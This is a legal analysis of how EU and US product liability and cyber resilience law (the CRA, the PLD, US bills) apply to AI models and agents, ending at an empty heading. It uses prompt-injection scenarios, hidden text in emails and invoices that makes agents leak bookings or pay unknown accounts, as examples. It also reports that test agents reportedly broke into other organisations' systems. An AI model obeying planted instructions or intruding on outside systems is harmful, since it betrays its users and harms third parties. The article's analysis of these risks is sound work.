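# Software product liability and cyber resilience law applied to AI models and agents

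## Background: how the law treats defective and insecure software

Software product liability law determines when the maker of a program must pay for harm the program causes. Cyber resilience law, which is newer, requires makers to build secure software and keep it secure after sale. Both were developed for ordinary programs and connected devices, but they now also apply to foundation models, which are large AI models trained for general use, and AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act, such as by running code or making purchases. The main laws are the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), and US product liability law, together with the bills that would extend it. Supporters expect these laws to make AI developers build safer products, but developers can also respond in cheaper ways, such as disclaiming responsibility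 in their contracts.

### Rules before sale, lawsuits after harm

Safety regulation sets duties that a maker must meet before it sells a product, and a public authority enforces them. An inspector can order a badly wired toaster off the shelves before it has hurt anyone. The CRA is a law of this kind. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that compliant products carry the CE marking, the European conformity label, and that national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules.

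Under liability law, a person who has been harmed can sue the maker, and a court may order the maker to pay. No inspector takes part, so the outcome depends on whether the victim can find the evidence and afford the case.

Safety rules and liability law each make up for a weakness in the other. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone points out that accidents can happen even when a company has complied with every safety rule. She is writing about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, which gives the people affected little beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority. Judges, in turn, can use safety rules as a benchmark for what a careful company would have done. Under the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the formal text of the PLD, a court must presume that a product was defective if the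 claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. In *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026), the lawyers Michot and Kristensen count the CRA among those rules. A security duty that only an authority can enforce may therefore still help a private person win a lawsuit.

### Negligence, strict liability, defect and pure economic loss

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. If a plumber forgets to tighten a joint and floods the flat below, the neighbour wins by showing that a reasonably careful plumber would have checked it.

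Strict liability does not depend on whether the maker took reasonable care. Suppose a toaster's thermostat sticks and the toaster burns down a kitchen, although the factory followed good practice. The family might lose a negligence case. Under strict liability the maker's diligence is not a defence, but the family must still prove its case, which under the PLD means proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

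A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect. A ladder whose rung snaps under a person of ordinary weight is defective, but a kitchen knife that cuts a finger is not, because everyone expects knives to cut. The PLD's test is based on what people may expect, while US courts often want the claimant to point to a safer design the maker could have used. Neither test is easy to apply to a model that answers millions of different questions and gets some of them wrong or answers them poorly.

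Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. For example, if a road crew cuts a power cable, a nearby bakery might lose a day's sales even though nobody is hurt and its ovens are undamaged. US tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, usually would not compensate the bakery. The European Union's directive also excludes such losses, though a claimant may still pursue them under other national rules.

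Software can be defective without being insecure. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) defines a bug as an error that makes a program behave in a way nobody anticipated, and a vulnerability as a bug that an attacker can use to expose, alter or block data. Two of the largest computer failures in history, which cost about $10 billion each, show the difference. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers slipped the NotPetya malware into a Ukrainian company's accounting software. In 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, with no attacker involved. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) deals with security, while product liability can apply to an unsafe program whether or not an attacker contributed to the harm.

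### Why software makers long escaped liability

Early commentators warned that software vendors would face ruinous lawsuits, according to Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability. Courts instead read software licences in ways that let vendors disclaim almost all liability.

Part of the explanation is that product liability developed around tangible goods that a maker sells, whereas a software vendor typically keeps ownership of the code and licenses the customer to use a copy. US courts have disagreed about whether code is a product at all. The EU's old directive, from 1985, covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers argued over whether that included software, according to the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*. If a US court classed software as goods, it would apply the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that US states share, but this did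 not necessarily help the customer. Musser cites a line of such cases in which judges enforced the vendor's limits on liability.

The kind of loss mattered more. US courts have let cases go ahead where software physically injured someone. Musser's examples are a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, a truck that stalled in an open intersection because of a chip in its fuel system, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The family in the baby monitor case still lost because its expert evidence on the software was inadequate. But most stand-alone software controls nothing physical. Its failures shut down businesses or expose records, and the economic loss rule usually blocks negligence claims for such losses.

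Judges justify that rule in two ways. When the parties are strangers, judges fear unlimited liability, since a moment's carelessness could bankrupt even a rich company. When the parties have a contract, judges think they should use it to settle who bears the loss. Software makes the first concern more serious because every copy of a program can fail at the same time, whereas a toaster factory may produce one defective unit in ten thousand. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls this problem correlated risk. The rule does not block every claim. In a 2014 case over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined eleven states' versions of the rule and found that six did not block the claims at an early stage of the case.

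Vendors used contracts to close most of the remaining gaps in their protection from liability. Their licences disclaim any promise that the software works and cap or exclude damages, and US courts routinely enforce those terms even against customers who had no chance to negotiate. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* notes that users of free software are in a still weaker position, because someone who paid nothing generally has no contract claim. US regulators have penalised companies for poor security, but Musser observes that this enforcement does not compensate the people who lost money. Vendors' near-immunity was never complete, but it was strongest for financial loss, which is also the harm a failing AI model will most often cause when it does office work.

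### The parts of an AI product and the four supply routes

Whereas older software often had one maker, an AI product usually has several, and a court or regulator has to decide which of them is responsible for what. For example, a hotel chain might offer an assistant for booking rooms. The assistant runs on a model, whose weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are a file that does nothing until a host loads it onto computers and runs it. The host may be the model's developer, a cloud company or the hotel chain. Customers use the model through an interface, which includes the chat window and the standing instructions and filters that shape what goes in and comes out. Tools connect the model to the reservation system and an email account, which makes it an agent. The hotel chain builds on the model. It chooses the model and the tools, writes the instructions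 and puts its own name on the product.

Suppose a guest's email contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the last hundred bookings to an outside address. This is called prompt injection. Someone plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were its user's instruction. If the assistant obeys, a lawyer could blame the training that left the model vulnerable, the lack of a filter, an email tool that sends without asking for approval, or the hotel chain's decision to give one assistant both guest records and outgoing mail. Up to four companies may have made those choices.

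Who can repair the fault depends a good deal on how the model reaches its users, and there are four routes.

- **Browser service.** A person opens a web page and types. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model overnight.
- **Installed app.** The user puts a program on a phone or laptop. Some apps carry a small model with them. Many are a window onto a model that runs elsewhere, so the user's device holds only part of the product.
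- **Programming interface.** Another company's software sends requests to the model and builds the answers into its own product, as the hotel chain's does. The developer keeps control of the weights but may know little about the final use.
- **Downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the file, and anyone may download and run it. Such a model is called open-weight. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old copies or make anyone switch.

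Rules written for goods that one party supplies to another apply most easily to installed apps. The PLD, according to its preamble, covers software whether it is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as a service. The CRA covers software that runs remotely under narrower conditions.

### The laws and their dates

The CRA is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. It takes effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents came first, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that it has begun. The PLD is a directive, so each member state must write it into national law. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, meaning those first supplied in the EU in the course of business, paid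 or free. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, only proposals. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products. Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car injures their child, and that AI deserves no special treatment (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A newer draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Democrats were preparing further AI liability legislation after winning both chambers of Congress in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

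| Law or proposal | Purpose | Who enforces it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 | Security duties for hardware and software sold in the EU | National market surveillance authorities | In force 10 December 2024; reporting duties since 11 September 2026; full application 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, without proof of fault | Injured people, in national courts | In force 8 December 2024; national laws due by 9 December 2026; covers products placed on the market after that date |
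| AI LEAD Act, S.2937 (US bill) | Treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue | The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private claimants, in federal courts | Introduced 29 September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act (US draft) | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Third parties who suffer harm, in court | Draft made public 7 October 2026 |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

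In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims outside product liability, chiefly those in which a victim must show that a company was at fault. It would have left each country's liability rules in place but changed how victims prove their cases. A court could have ordered the company to hand over technical documents once the claim looked plausible, even before the victim sued. Once the victim had established the other elements of the claim, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company disproved it. For AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class, this presumption would have applied only where proving causation was excessively difficult.

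On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal. It said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The US vice president, JD Vance, had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone accepts that American pressure may have contributed, but thinks the proposal was already in trouble. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file supports this view, as it shows that the Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the law premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

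One example of this gap, from Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*, is a job applicant whom a recruitment system rejects for discriminatory reasons. The PLD does not help because the applicant has suffered no injury or property damage. The applicant must rely on national law and show what went wrong inside a system that only the company can inspect. The withdrawn directive might not have helped either, because its preamble excluded harm from a human decision that an AI system had merely informed, and recruiters often make the final choice themselves. Frattone thought that judges could have read the exclusion narrowly where the system had in substance shaped the decision. Frattone found the proposal's key thresholds vague but still concluded that its withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected the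 withdrawal to change little.

The argument reopened in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly got into other organisations' systems. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the dispute now extends to harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on trimming the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it do not yet apply.

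## Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware, software and some of the remote processing they depend on. The definition does not mention AI. Coverage depends on how a company supplies a model, so the Act can cover a model in a phone app and exclude the same model in a browser tab.

The Act's wording left companies unsure where several of its boundaries lay, so the European Commission published guidance on them on 27 July 2026 under the reference C(2026) 5252. The guidance has 84 pages and 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the security firm SCHUTZWERK. The Commission has approved the content but will formally adopt it only once every language version exists, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide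 cyberresilienceact.eu. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the law firm Lewis Silkin still expects national authorities to be guided by the document.

Another law firm, Orrick, notes that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the CRA fits with the AI Act. For now, anyone applying the CRA to an AI model has to rely largely on examples about banking apps, thermostats and e-readers.

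### The scope test

The product must be software or hardware. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give phone apps, downloadable programs, printer drivers and laptop operating systems as examples of software that qualifies. Components that a company sells separately also qualify, which matters for AI models because other firms often build on them.

The Act covers a product only if its intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The connection can be physical, such as a cable or radio link, or logical, meaning through a software interface. It can also be indirect, through a larger system. The preamble to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), lists network sockets, pipes, files and programming interfaces as examples of logical connections. Orrick explains that, under the final guidance, the source must deliberately encode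 information that the destination can decode, so a bare electrical signal does not count. Almost any AI app or agent meets this requirement, since an app sends text to a server and an agent operates other software. A model that runs entirely on a laptop probably meets it too, because its foreseeable uses include running on a connected machine and exchanging files with other programs.

The Act covers a product only if the maker also supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under the preamble, signs of commercial activity can include not only a price but also an intention to earn money from other services through the software, or a requirement that users let the maker process their personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. By that standard, a free chatbot app that sells upgrades is a commercial product, and one that requires users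 to let the maker train on their personal conversations most likely is too. Lewis Silkin points out that the maker's location is irrelevant, so an American or Chinese developer with European users is in the same position as a French one.

The Act lets makers release unfinished software that does not comply, such as a "preview" of an app, but only for as long as they need to test it and gather feedback.

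The requirement that software be supplied to the user excludes more AI products than any other condition. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* reports that users must obtain the software and run it on a system on their own side. In the Commission's words, software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses does not become a product "on that basis alone". The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because it described remote access alongside downloading as a way of making software available. Read literally, that passage could have extended the Act to browser services, although the Commission's staff had already written in the FAQs that standalone cloud software was not a product.

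The Commission excludes web pages, even though they run some code on the visitor's device. It also excludes progressive web apps, which are websites that a user can open from the home screen like an app. It includes browser extensions, as well as apps built with web technology but packaged for local installation. An AI assistant is therefore a product when it runs in a browser extension but not when it runs on a web page.

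The CRA excludes some products because other laws already govern their security. The law firm CMS's guide *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* lists pacemakers, control software in approved vehicles, and certified aircraft software as examples. The Act also excludes products meant only for national security or defence.

### When remote processing counts as part of the product

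If the Act stopped at the user's device, it would miss the models that many apps reach remotely. It therefore treats a remote data processing solution as part of the product, provided that all three of these conditions hold:

- the processing takes place at a distance;
- without it, the product could not perform one of its functions;
- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone did so under its responsibility.

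According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, "at a distance" typically means outside the user's own environment. Cloud computing is the standard case, but in its March draft the Commission also counted servers on the manufacturer's premises.

The condition about functions covers any function, not only the main one, and SCHUTZWERK notes that a manual alternative does not automatically exclude a remote function. If a notes app has an optional button that summarises a page, the remote model behind the button can count as part of the product even though the app works without it. But the Commission excludes internal systems such as a manufacturer's personnel records and the pipelines that build and test its code. The draft also excluded the analysis of usage data purely for statistics or future product development. By analogy, the computers on which a developer trains its next model are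 outside the product, even if the training data comes from the app's users.

An app maker's own model differs from one it rents in who is responsible for the design. In the draft, the European Commission explained that software developed by a contractor counts as the manufacturer's own if the contractor built it solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications, but an existing service that the manufacturer licenses does not, even with slight changes. Who runs the software is not decisive, so a manufacturer's own program is still covered when it runs on a cloud company's machines, as SCHUTZWERK confirms for the final version.

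The Act also limits how much of the manufacturer's remote systems count as part of the product. According to the preamble, the rules on remote processing do not require measures to protect the manufacturer's whole network. In its draft, the Commission also excluded the underlying hardware from the product, although the manufacturer must still consider the risks that hardware creates.

### Six AI products under the test

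**A chatbot used only in a browser** is outside the Act on the Commission's reading, because the user obtains no software to operate and the website supports no other product. The website would be covered if it performed a function for a product that the Act covers. The Commission's draft gives the example of a login page that issues the credentials a product needs to work. A chatbot company whose phone app relies on such a page would have to treat the page as part of the app.

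**An app whose maker runs its own model remotely** is covered, and so is the remote model. The preamble describes a similar case, a mobile app that needs an API or database that the manufacturer developed. Applying this to a model is a small extension, because the model runs remotely, the app cannot answer without it, and the app's maker developed it.

The draft's broader rule covers the places where the processing necessary for a function happens, and for a chatbot that place is the model. A developer could still try to exclude its model by citing the Commission's banking example, in which a customer orders a transfer in a banking app. In the draft's version, the interface that receives the order belongs to the product, but the bank's ledger does not, because it does not deal directly with the app or support one of its functions. The developer might argue that its model also sits behind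 an interface that handles the app's requests. The comparison is weak because the ledger records transactions for the whole bank, whereas the model produces the answer that the app displays.

An app maker that downloads someone else's open-weight model and runs it on rented servers is harder to classify. The serving software may be its own, but it did not develop the model. The draft supports treating the model either as part of the product or as a third-party component. It excludes products that the manufacturer merely licenses, but it also treats an application that the manufacturer "created or acquired" and deployed on a cloud platform as the manufacturer's own. The question will remain open until the Commission or a court addresses it. In both cases, the app maker has to deal with the model's security risks.

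**An app that calls another company's model** is covered, but the remote model is not part of the app. The draft's banking app is a similar case, because an outside firm wrote and runs its customer support chat. The chat performs one of the app's functions, but the bank did not develop it, so the Commission treats it like a third-party component. The bank must assess the risk that an attacker could use the chat to impersonate it. It must also build protections into the app and check the supplier. CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* applies the same approach to AI. A business that builds in a model through a provider's interface and markets the product under its own name is the manufacturer. CMS warns that an update by the provider can change the product's security assumptions overnight.

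The model's developer may owe no CRA duties for that use of its model. It might owe them if it also distributes a client library, a small program that customers build into their apps to reach the model. The library is downloadable software that doesn't work without the remote model, so the model might count as remote processing for the library. This reading is an inference from the definitions, and the Commission has not endorsed it. If it is correct, the Act would cover many model interfaces because of their client libraries.

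**A coding agent installed on a laptop** is covered because the user obtains it and runs it locally. It also makes nearly every kind of connection listed in the preamble, since it reads files, starts other programs and sends requests over the network. The remote model belongs to the product if the agent's maker also developed it, but a rival's model chosen by the user is a component. What legally counts as the product could therefore depend on a menu setting, which complicates the risk assessment that the manufacturer must prepare before sale.

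**Downloadable weights** meet the condition that browser chatbots fail, because users obtain the file and run it on their own systems. It is still unsettled whether weights count as software and whether a free release counts as commercial.

**A model used only inside its developer's company** is outside the Act because the company doesn't supply it to anyone, and so never makes it available on the market. CMS gives the example of a claims system that an insurer builds for its own operations. A powerful unreleased model is in the same legal position, whatever the company's employees or other agents can do with it.

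| Case | Does the CRA apply? | Status of the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used only in a browser | No | A remote service, unless it supports another product | Commission's reading |
| App whose maker runs its own model remotely | Yes | Part of the product | The Act's preamble, applied to models by inference |
| App that calls another company's model | Yes, to the app | A component that the app's maker must assess | Inference from the Commission's support-chat example |
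| Coding agent installed on a laptop | Yes | Part of the product if the agent's maker developed it; otherwise a component | Commission's reading for the agent; inference for the model |
| Downloadable weights | Disputed | Depends on whether weights are code and on the terms of release | Inference |
| Model used only inside its developer's company | No | Never supplied | CMS's reading of in-house software, applied to models by inference |

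### Why the same model can be in or out

The CRA applies to a phone app for an AI model and the remote processing that supports the app, but not to browser access to the same model. This is so even if both routes return the same answer from the same server, and prompt injection could manipulate the model's output through either one. The difference arises because the CRA belongs to a family of EU laws about goods placed on the market, so it covers remote processing only as part of such a product. Its stated purpose is to have manufacturers secure their products "in their entirety", which does not extend to a service with no product attached.

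A separate law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud providers to manage their security risks. According to the preamble, it applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger. A small start-up with a browser-only chatbot may therefore fall under neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor NIS2. A large developer with an app may fall under both. Developers also have a reason to keep a product in the browser, since it may then fall outside the Act, although the PLD covers cloud software more widely.

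Well before the guidance appeared, DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), a position paper from a technology trade association, called for urgent clarity on how far the Act would reach into cloud services. The Commission responded with its three conditions and, in the draft, applied them to the usual ways of buying cloud computing. If a manufacturer runs its own program on rented computing capacity or a rented platform, the program can be part of the product, but a finished application that it rents is a component.

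That settles where the boundary lies, but it doesn't answer the objection to double regulation. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* welcomed much of the final text but said it still exposed cloud services to duplicate duties under the CRA and NIS2. The Commission's draft had offered a partial remedy by letting manufacturers reuse evidence of compliance with the detailed NIS2 rules when assessing a product. Having two laws also makes some sense, since NIS2 deals with how a provider runs its systems and the CRA with whether a particular product is secure. But for a company whose main system is one model serving one app, much of the work required by the two laws will overlap.

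### Are model weights "computer code"?

Article 3(4) defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code", but the Act does not define computer code. The program that loads and runs a model is clearly software, whereas it is unclear whether the weights are, because they are only numbers.

In the March draft, the European Commission wrote that computer code can generally mean machine code or source code. A processor executes machine code directly. Source code is written in a programming language, and another program must translate or interpret it. The final guidance also includes both kinds, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

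Weights fit neither description well, because a processor does not execute them and nobody writes them in a programming language. A separate program reads the numbers and multiplies them with the user's input, much as a spreadsheet program reads the figures in a file. The preamble also gives some support to the view that weights are not software, because it refers at one point to "software and data" that people share openly. If the legislators regarded data as separate from software, a file of numbers looks more like data.

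The opposing argument, that weights count as code, rests on what they do. In an ordinary program, written instructions determine how the program responds. In a model, the weights mostly determine the response, and the program around them can be short and nearly identical from one model to the next. On this view, training is a way of producing a program, and the running software interprets the weights much as an interpreter handles source code. The Commission's word "generally" leaves room for other kinds of code. The preamble also says that the Act's security requirements should be technology-neutral, and a definition that left out the part of an AI system that determines most of its behaviour would fit poorly with that aim. Garberding (2026), in a slide presentation on the CRA and AI, lists weights beside training data, prompts and conventional dependencies when asking what an inventory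 of an AI system's parts should contain. That shows how security specialists think about weights, but it does not establish the legal meaning of "code".

On the wording alone, the narrower view is stronger. Even so, it would not exclude most releases from the Act, because developers rarely publish only the weights. A typical download may also include configuration files and code for running the model, and some file formats can carry executable instructions. CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that ran malicious code when loaded. A release that includes code is at least partly software. The dispute would then be about whether the manufacturer's duties also cover the weights, for instance a weakness introduced in training, or only the accompanying files.

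The classification of weights also matters much less once someone builds them into an app, because the app is a product and its manufacturer has to consider the security of everything in it. The rule on remote processing refers to data processing as a whole, so a developer could hardly claim that its servers' software was part of the app but the model's calculations were not. The classification matters most when a company supplies only a downloadable model.

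### Open-source rules and free open-weight models

If weights are software, a developer that gives them away may still benefit from the Act's special treatment of free and open-source software. The Commission requires the developer both to share the source code openly and to use a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software. Code that only paying customers can see does not qualify, whatever its licence. The Cybersecurity Coalition had feared that the definition was too narrow, but credits the Commission with accepting common ways of sharing code upstream and downstream.

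Many open-weight models might not meet this definition. A licence that forbids certain uses or excludes large competitors does not give everyone the freedom to use the model. Even with a permissive licence, it is unclear what counts as a model's source code. It could be the weights, because people alter them when they fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). In the draft, the Commission explained that access to source code matters because people cannot otherwise modify or meaningfully reuse software. A person with a model's weights can do both. The source code could also be the training code and data, without which nobody can rebuild the model or see how it came to behave as it does. The Commission has not chosen between these positions.

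Open-source software counts as commercial only if its maker earns money from it, and the preamble says it doesn't matter how the development was financed. Other free software falls under the general rule, under which a company can act commercially without charging anything. A business that released model weights for free under a restrictive licence, to attract customers to its cloud service, would therefore be at real risk of taking on all the duties of a manufacturer.

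The final guidance, as Orrick summarises it, still treats free software as commercial, even if it qualifies as open source, when the publisher uses it to earn money from other products or services. In the Commission's draft examples, a free marketplace app is commercial because people buy goods through it, and so is a free app for private internet connections whose users can pay for extra servers. By contrast, the draft does not treat a company's free programming library as commercial, even though the company also uses it inside a paid product, because the company earns nothing from supplying the library.

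A free model that anyone can run without contacting the developer resembles the library. The developer may benefit from goodwill, from outside improvements or from using the same model in its own products, but it receives no payment through the downloaded copy. A free coding agent that connects by default to the developer's paid model is closer to the app for private connections, and the developer would probably be its manufacturer. These are inferences, and the two cases can be hard to distinguish. A regulator could reasonably argue either way about a free model whose documentation steers every user towards the developer's paid hosting.

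The Act can treat paid and free versions of a model differently even when their code is almost identical. A company that sells an enterprise edition for customers to install is the manufacturer of that edition. Orrick explains that the company has only the duties of an open-source software steward for the free edition. The Act does not cover an individual who publishes a free edition.

A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable, without placing it on the market. It must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. According to CMS, a steward's further duties depend on the help it gives. A steward that provides development infrastructure must report severe incidents, and one that contributes engineers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A steward does not have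 to put the software through a conformity assessment and may not use the CE marking.

These lighter duties suit a foundation that maintains a library for twenty years, but model developers often behave differently. They may publish a file, answer questions for a few months and then move on to its successor. It is hard to say that a developer provides sustained support if it never intended to maintain the model, so it might be neither a manufacturer nor a steward. A developer that keeps issuing corrected versions would then have more duties than one that abandons its model on the day of release, which weakens the incentive to keep models secure. The preamble narrows this gap somewhat by counting the hosting of software as a form of sustained support. The Cybersecurity Coalition has the opposite concern and complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations whose support is only incidental.

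Whoever builds a free model into a commercial product must carry out due diligence on it, report any vulnerabilities they find to its maintainers and take responsibility for the finished product. Under the draft, a public repository that only hosts a free software package has no duties of its own. In the view of the law firm CMS, rather than the Commission, fine-tuning is a strong sign of a substantial modification, which makes the person responsible for it a manufacturer. A modification is legally substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Fine-tuning a model to write in a company's house style might well not be substantial, but training a text summariser to operate payment tools almost certainly would be.

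## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of an AI product

Suppose a company sells an agent that small businesses install on their laptops. The agent reads email, opens attached invoices and pays them through the customer's accounting program. The company wrote the agent's software but rents the model from a larger developer. The Cyber Resilience Act covers this agent because it is installed software with a network connection, and the company that sells it has all the duties of a manufacturer. The reporting duties already apply, and the rest start on 11 December 2027.

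### Risk assessment and security requirements

The manufacturer begins with a written assessment of the product's cybersecurity risks. The Act requires the manufacturer to consider the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable uses, the environment where it will run, the assets that need protection and how long people will use the product. For the invoice agent, the assets include bank details and the power to make payments, and the environment includes email from strangers. Telling customers in the manual to open only trusted messages would not remove the risk from strangers' email, because the manufacturer can reasonably foresee that the agent will read unsolicited mail.

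According to Orrick, the Commission's final guidance says that a manufacturer must reach the level of security the Act requires and may not judge these risks by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot achieve that level, the manufacturer may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the product's purpose.

Annex I to the Act lists thirteen properties that a product must have where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. The list is general, and the manufacturer chooses how to meet it. The right-hand column below shows what some of these properties could mean for the invoice agent.

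| Annex I requirement | Possible measure in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings | The user approves each payment unless they switch approval off |
| Integrity of data, commands and configuration | Text in an invoice cannot change the agent's standing instructions |
| Data minimisation | The agent sends the model one invoice, not the whole mailbox |
| Limited attack surface | The agent has no web browsing or file-sharing tool that it does not need |
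| Reduced impact of incidents | A daily spending limit, and payments only to known suppliers |
| Records of internal activity | A log of what the agent read and did, with an opt-out for the user |

If a requirement does not suit the product, the manufacturer may explain why in its technical documentation. The manufacturer must still address any related risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

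### Prompt injection and "known exploitable vulnerabilities"

Annex I also requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. With ordinary software, a manufacturer can check public databases of flaws and install the patches. Prompt injection has no complete patch. A well-written database program keeps commands separate from data, so it stores a customer's name as data even if the name looks like a command. A language model receives a user's request and the text of an invoice as one stream of words, and nothing in its design reliably marks which words it should follow as instructions. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

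*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, a flaw that has for decades let attackers plant code in web pages. The comparison may be optimistic, because a programmer can permanently fix a particular cross-site scripting flaw but may not be able to do the same for prompt injection. In the paper's tests on AI-powered security tools, all 14 variants of the attack succeeded. The paper also lists critical prompt injection flaws that researchers had disclosed in coding assistants already in use, including GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer and Google Jules.

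Those tests involved 2025 tools that routinely connect to hostile systems, so the result is not an estimate for today's office agents. But even a low success rate can matter when attackers can try repeatedly. If each planted message independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent a hundred would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The Act may prohibit the sale of such an agent, depending on how strictly one reads the requirement. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. In its March 2026 draft, the European Commission treated a vulnerability as known if it appeared in a prominent public database. A researcher's report, the manufacturer's own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media could also make it known. Almost any agent that reads strangers' text has a weakness that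 fits this description, so on the strict reading nobody may sell one in the EU. The requirement has no exception for weaknesses that nobody can fix, and a legislator might reasonably want to keep an agent that can make payments off the market until someone can secure it.

The risk-based reading relies on the list's introductory words, which apply each requirement "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and where applicable. The Commission adopted this reading in its draft guidance, which left the manufacturer to decide whether it could sell the product securely, given how severe the vulnerability is, how easily an attacker could use it and what damage could follow. Orrick's summary of the final guidance also supports this reading. According to the summary, manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk and may sell a product once they have dealt sufficiently with what remains.

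The guidance therefore favours mitigation over a ban, but its support is weaker than it looks. The passage in the draft mainly concerned vulnerabilities discovered shortly before release, when a manufacturer must choose between delaying the product and fixing it afterwards, which is a different problem from a weakness that persists in every version.

One way to reconcile the two readings is to distinguish the model's general weakness from a particular way of exploiting it in the product. The manufacturer can manage, but not eliminate, the risk that a model will sometimes obey planted text. But if planted text in an invoice can make this agent pay an unknown account without approval, the manufacturer can remove that vulnerability by requiring approval. On this view, the same model could be lawful in an agent that drafts replies and unlawful in one that pays unknown accounts without approval.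 The Commission has not drawn this distinction, and its guidance would not bind a court that preferred the strict reading.

### Components and the list of parts

The rented model counts as a component, so the manufacturer must exercise due diligence over it. In one of the draft's examples, an e-reader company stores customers' e-books with an outside cloud provider, and the Commission expected the company to protect the connection with authentication, encryption and integrity checks. In the invoice agent, those measures would stop an impostor from posing as the model, but they would not prevent the real model from following instructions in a malicious invoice. The agent's manufacturer would also need to test how the model behaves inside the product.

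The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It does not have to publish the list, but a market surveillance authority can ask for it. The Act defines the list as covering components included in the product's software, so it is unclear whether a rented model that runs elsewhere belongs on it. A list without the model's name and version would not identify the component that determines most of what the agent does.

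A manufacturer that reports a component's vulnerability to the component's maintainer must also share any fix it has written. The Commission's draft limits the reporting duty to faults in the component itself and excludes faults that arise from combining it with other code. Prompt injection is hard to classify this way because the tendency to follow planted text comes from the model, while the ability to make payments comes from the agent. The draft encourages manufacturers to pass on what they learn in such cases but does not require it. Model developers may therefore never hear about some of the ways their models fail in other companies' products.

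### Conformity assessment for agents, AI browsers and voice assistants

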